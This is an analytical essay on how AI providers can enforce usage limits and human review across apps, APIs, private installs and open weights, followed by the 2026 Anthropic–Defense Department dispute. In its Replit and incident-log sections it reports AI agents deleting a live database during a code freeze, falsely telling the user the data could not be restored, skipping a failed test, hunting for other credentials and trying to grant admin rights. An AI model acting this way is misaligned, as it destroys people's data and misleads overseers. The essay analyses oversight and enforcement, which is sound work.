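The deployer has the most control in its own app. Because Claude Code is its own product, Anthropic can link a user's requests and follow a task from start to finish. It can measure how long the agent works before it stops and how often the user interrupts. It can't tell whether the user read the prompts he approved, but it can tell whether anyone answered prompts during a session.

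Many customers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. Anthropic has "no reliable way" to link separate API requests into sessions, so its study of customers' agents had to analyse each action on its own.

Suppose two employers use the same model to score job applicants. At one, a recruiter reads every application before deciding. At the other, software rejects everyone who scores below 60. Both send the model an application with the same instruction to score it. If the provider could link each employer's requests, it would learn how many applications the model scored and how quickly, but not what happened to the scores. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that seems to run by itself may have "human review downstream that we cannot observe". It also can't tell whether the financial trades its models order go through,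 and it believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were tests.

Agents that delegate work to other agents make supervision even harder to detect. The first agent's instructions reach the second where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks as if a person had authorised it. A provider that saw only the second agent's request could easily mistake the first agent for a supervisor. In Claude Code, Anthropic deals with this by checking the task when the first agent hands it over.

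A customer can also run a model inside its own secured systems. American national security agencies use a version called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the usage policy for the military's work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The customer has far more control because it runs the computers and employs the users. It could measure how long its reviewers take to approve something, as the Israeli army could with Lavender, which the supplier could not do.

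The developer has even less control over a model whose weights can be downloaded. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without contacting the developer. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse some requests, but a skilled user can train those refusals away. If another company builds an app on the downloaded model, that company becomes the deployer and can monitor and restrict the app's users.

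| Setting | Can the deployer or supplier see the use? | Can it tell whether a person supervises? | How can it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own app | Yes, whole sessions | Partly, from settings, approvals and interruptions | Block actions, change the defaults, suspend the user |
| API | Individual requests | Rarely, because review may happen in the customer's software or office | Refuse requests, limit or close the account |
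| Customer's private installation | Only what the customer shares | No, unless the customer provides evidence | Train the model before delivery, withhold new versions, end the contract |
| Downloadable weights | No | No | Train the model before release, sue over a breach of the licence |

The second condition is the hardest to meet in every setting. A provider can often see that someone is using its model to screen job applicants, but a ban on all such screening would also stop employers whose recruiters read every application.

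### The Replit deletion

Telling a model about a limit doesn't enforce it, even in the deployer's own app. Jason Lemkin had imposed a code freeze, telling Replit's coding agent to change nothing without his permission, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

Lemkin's instruction went only to the model, which had to detect it, interpret it and give it priority over its other objectives. The database received a valid command from software with permission to delete records, and carried it out.

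Replit could have enforced the freeze by taking away the agent's permission to write to the live database, or by having other software reject the commands. It could also have given the agent a separate copy to work on, which would have protected the live data even if Lemkin had never declared a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically.

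Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a live database, and another that retried a command to release new software with an option that skipped a preliminary test the command had just failed. Because the second agent could skip the test, the test was little stronger than an instruction.

Instructions are still useful because models usually follow them, and a deployer can use them to express wishes that no permission setting covers. They work best when backed by a separate check. In auto mode, for example, Claude is instructed not to work around a block, but if it tries anyway, its next attempt has to pass the same check.

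### What each means of enforcement can limit

Restricting the agent's tools and credentials would have been the most direct protection for Lemkin's database. An agent without permission to delete records can't delete them, even if it badly misreads a request. Missing permissions can also make an agent stop and ask a person for access. In Anthropic's analysis of why Claude Code stopped by itself, 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials or access.

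However, the agent may find other credentials. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent that failed to log in began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that auto mode prevented this. The deployer therefore has to limit which credentials the agent can find and which it can create. Even then, the agent can make mistakes with the permissions it has, such as sending the wrong email.

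An isolated environment, or sandbox, protects against mistakes that nobody predicted, but it takes work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability. A task that needs the internet also requires a gap in the isolation. Sandboxing does little to prevent harm that comes from the model's answer. A hiring model in a perfect sandbox can still score an applicant unfairly, and the employer can still reject her because of that score.

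Limits on run length cap how much work an agent can do unsupervised. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns in Claude Code lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in late September, while the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A one-hour limit would have interrupted almost no turns. A shorter limit would have brought more users back to check, but it would not have stopped an agent from deleting a database within seconds of starting.

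Spending limits can apply to an agent's purchases or to its use of the model. A $100 daily limit on purchases caps what the agent can waste in a shop each day, but a $100 limit on model use caps only the customer's bill, and the agent could do far more than $100 of damage before reaching it. A provider can apply either kind of usage limit to an API account, but it can't reliably apply one to a single task unless it can tell which requests belong together.

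Mandatory confirmation is easiest to enforce in the deployer's own app, because the deployer controls the software that holds the action until the user confirms it. Over an API, the customer's program usually carries out the action, so the customer could leave out the confirmation or have the program answer "yes" automatically. If auto mode repeatedly blocks an agent running in the background, Claude Code sensibly ends the process, because there is no user to ask. But the approval experiments showed that a user who is present may approve a dangerous command without recognising the danger.

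Verified access lets a deployer set different limits for different customers. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to allow the CDC's legitimate work. Verifying a customer's identity can justify giving it a more permissive model, but doesn't show whether the customer's staff will review the model's output.

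Staged access gives a deployer time to find problems before more people depend on a system, and can limit how many people an error affects at first. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams, but initially left it optional for large organisations and API customers so that their administrators could review the change. Staged access doesn't help if an error is rare enough to appear only after the wider release.

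Monitoring can find misuse that the deployer didn't anticipate. Commercial versions of Claude have safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. They work best when the request is evidence of the violation, as when someone asks for help stealing data. A request to score a job applicant looks harmless, and whether the employer breaks the rule against unsupervised decisions depends on what they do with the score.

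False alarms also make monitoring hard to use for enforcement. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests break a rule, and a monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 900 violations and 4,950 permitted requests, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. A deployer could use those flags to choose cases for investigation, but suspending every flagged customer would mostly punish people who followed the rules.

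A deployer can suspend access quickly when it hosts the model, but removing a private installation can take longer. In March 2026, the US Defense Department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Suspension also can't undo earlier harm, and a suspended customer may switch to a competitor or a downloaded model.

Training a model to refuse certain requests is the only one of these measures that comes with the model wherever it runs, so it can protect against some misuse even where the developer can't monitor use, provided nobody retrains the model. But a refusal depends on what the model can infer from its input. A model that refuses to choose bombing targets might still analyse them for a human reviewer, and it can't verify that the reviewer exists.

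### Usage policies and human review

OpenAI and Anthropic both address unsupervised decisions in their usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, credit, medicine, law enforcement and national security.

Anthropic's September 2025 policy defines the review more specifically. In fields such as law, healthcare, insurance, finance and employment, a qualified professional must check the model's advice or decision before it becomes final or reaches the person it concerns. Anthropic's customer must also disclose that it used AI. These requirements apply to consumer services, not to dealings between businesses.

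OpenAI's rule covers government decisions that Anthropic's list of consumer services leaves out. Only Anthropic specifies who must do the reviewing, so an employer could more easily argue under OpenAI's wording that a junior assistant with no authority to disagree had provided "human review". Neither company could detect a reviewer who approves every result without reading it.

A deployer can enforce some parts of such a policy technically, by blocking plainly prohibited requests or building a confirmation step into its own app. For human review outside the app, it relies on the contract. To verify that this review happens, a provider could require customers to record review times and rejections, and could audit those records. An audit would cost money and might expose confidential information, but it would provide evidence that API requests can't.

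### Can a general-purpose model have an operational design domain?

A carmaker can define an operational design domain in terms that a car can measure, such as road type and speed. A general-purpose model receives only text and images, which often don't show whether the conditions for safe use are met. "Use only where a qualified doctor will check the answer" is a clear condition, but the model can't observe whether anyone has met it.

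An agent built for a particular job is easier to limit. Auto mode has a setting that lists the trusted code repositories, storage and internal services. By default, it includes only the repository the user is working in. The classifier also applies more than 20 default rules to block actions such as sending internal data elsewhere or changing shared systems. This resembles a map restriction in a car, because software can compare an action's destination with a list. But the classifier also has to interpret what the action would do, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

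*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al.) proposes "autonomy certificates". An outside body would evaluate an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its model, tools and environment. A coding agent might qualify to work alone on a test database but need approval to change a live one. The proposal suits general-purpose models well because the same model could have different limits in different settings. But somebody would still have to build those limits into software, because a certificate alone would not stop users from exceeding them.

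These examples suggest that a deployer can set an operational design domain for an agent if it defines the domain by tools, data and destinations. The deployer can't set one for the model in general, or one that depends on a person's attention.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

A 2026 dispute tested whether a supplier can keep such limits when a military runs the model in its own systems. The US Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude Gov under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while negotiating a new deployment, the Department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

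Anthropic argued that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. This is close to a claim about an operational design domain, because it concerns what the system can safely do. Anthropic made a similar argument about surveillance when it warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but it also argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with large amounts of personal data. A more reliable model would weaken the argument about weapons, but it could strengthen the legal objection by making surveillance more effective.

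The Department objected to a supplier deciding which lawful military operations its product could support. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. The concern has some merit, because commanders need to know before an operation whether their software will work. Anthropic responded that it had never objected to a particular operation, that military decisions belonged to the Department, and that it would help if the Department preferred to switch suppliers.

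Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic called these threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The company refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department later formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

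According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company can influence a model only before the Department deploys it, and the government tests each version before deployment. After that, Anthropic's staff can't log in to a Department system to change or disable a running model, and the company can't send an update without the Department's approval. The brief is one side's argument, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic lacks hidden access to deployed models.

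Anthropic therefore meets none of the three conditions. It can't tell whether the military is using Claude in an autonomous weapon or whether an officer reviews what Claude produces, and it can't stop a running copy. The Department could break the two restrictions without Anthropic's knowledge. Unless Anthropic changed how a future version behaved, the "veto" that Hegseth objected to was only a contractual right.

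The Department's case relied heavily on that last possibility. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the court's opinion, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights, as well as an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

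### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argues that its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's because its models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates the safety software.

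| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Contract on autonomous weapons | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibits the model from independently directing them where law, regulation or policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | In systems the government controls | In the cloud, not on devices in the field |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic can't see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
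| Company staff | Access only if the Department grants it | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance take part |

If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, it meets the first and third conditions much better than Anthropic's does. OpenAI can examine requests as they arrive, and refuse them or end the service. Keeping the model off devices in the field also rules out some weapons, such as a drone that must choose targets after losing its connection.

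OpenAI says it is "confident" that the military can't use its models to power autonomous weapons, because fully autonomous ones would need the model on the device. But a model in a distant data centre could choose a drone's target over a data link while simpler software on board flew the drone. Delays and lost connections would make this impractical for some weapons, but not necessarily for a slow aircraft attacking a fixed site. The cloud-only rule excludes only weapons that carry the model on board, and OpenAI's classifiers would have to detect the others.

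The second condition would also be hard to check with those classifiers. A request to rank possible targets could look the same whether an officer will review the answer for an hour, for 20 seconds, or not at all. OpenAI's staff might learn how the military uses the answers, but OpenAI's statement doesn't specify how much they can see or whether they can stop an operation.

The contract also prohibits less than the red line does. It permits "all lawful purposes", and prohibits the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". The Department's directive on autonomous weapons leaves the required level of human judgment flexible, so the clause might not apply to every weapon that most people would call autonomous. The wording on high-stakes decisions similarly covers only those for which existing rules require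 human approval. OpenAI's general usage policies would require human review in more cases.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen its limits. The published wording partly supports this. The testing requirement gives the date of the weapons directive, but the clause on human control refers to law and policy without a date. A lawyer for the Department could argue that this means whatever policy is in force at the time.

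On 2 March, OpenAI added language that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. It also said the Department had agreed not to use OpenAI's services in intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency without a new agreement. A ban on a whole agency is easier to enforce than a ban on "intentional" surveillance, because a deployer can more easily check which organisation holds an account than establish what an analyst intended.

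OpenAI's arrangement gives it more technical power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had. The Department accepted this from OpenAI, which had agreed to "all lawful purposes". This suggests that the contract term mattered more than the supplier's technical control. According to a filing quoted in Anthropic's brief, the government told the California court that its actions against Anthropic "would not have occurred" had the company accepted the term. OpenAI told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

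### What the courts decided

On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation under the first of the two laws was unlawful. It noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The Department had also kept negotiating after the designation, and Michael had written to Anthropic that "we are very close here". The court confirmed that the Department could still choose another supplier.

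On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result under the second law, voting two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the Department's supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to keep it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the law covers such changes even if the company's motives are good.

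The two courts largely agree on the technology. Anthropic can't access a copy that the military is already running, but it shapes each new version through training. The majority gave more weight to Anthropic's influence over new versions because the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Department will need newer models, and each one will reflect its maker's choices. Testing before deployment reduces this risk, but nobody can test a general-purpose model on every request it might receive in a war.

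This reasoning is weak because it applies to every developer that keeps improving its models. It applies even more clearly to OpenAI, which can update its classifiers while the military is using the system. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law targets deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

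Anthropic had proposed less drastic ways to address the Department's concerns, including acceptance tests, limits on deployment for particular missions, and restrictions only on systems that might plausibly involve autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. The Department, which can see how its staff use the model, would enforce these measures. The majority accepted that the Secretary could make a "clean break" instead of investigating every possible use by every contractor.

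Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Department can keep Claude out of its systems unless the appeals court or the Supreme Court overturns the September ruling.
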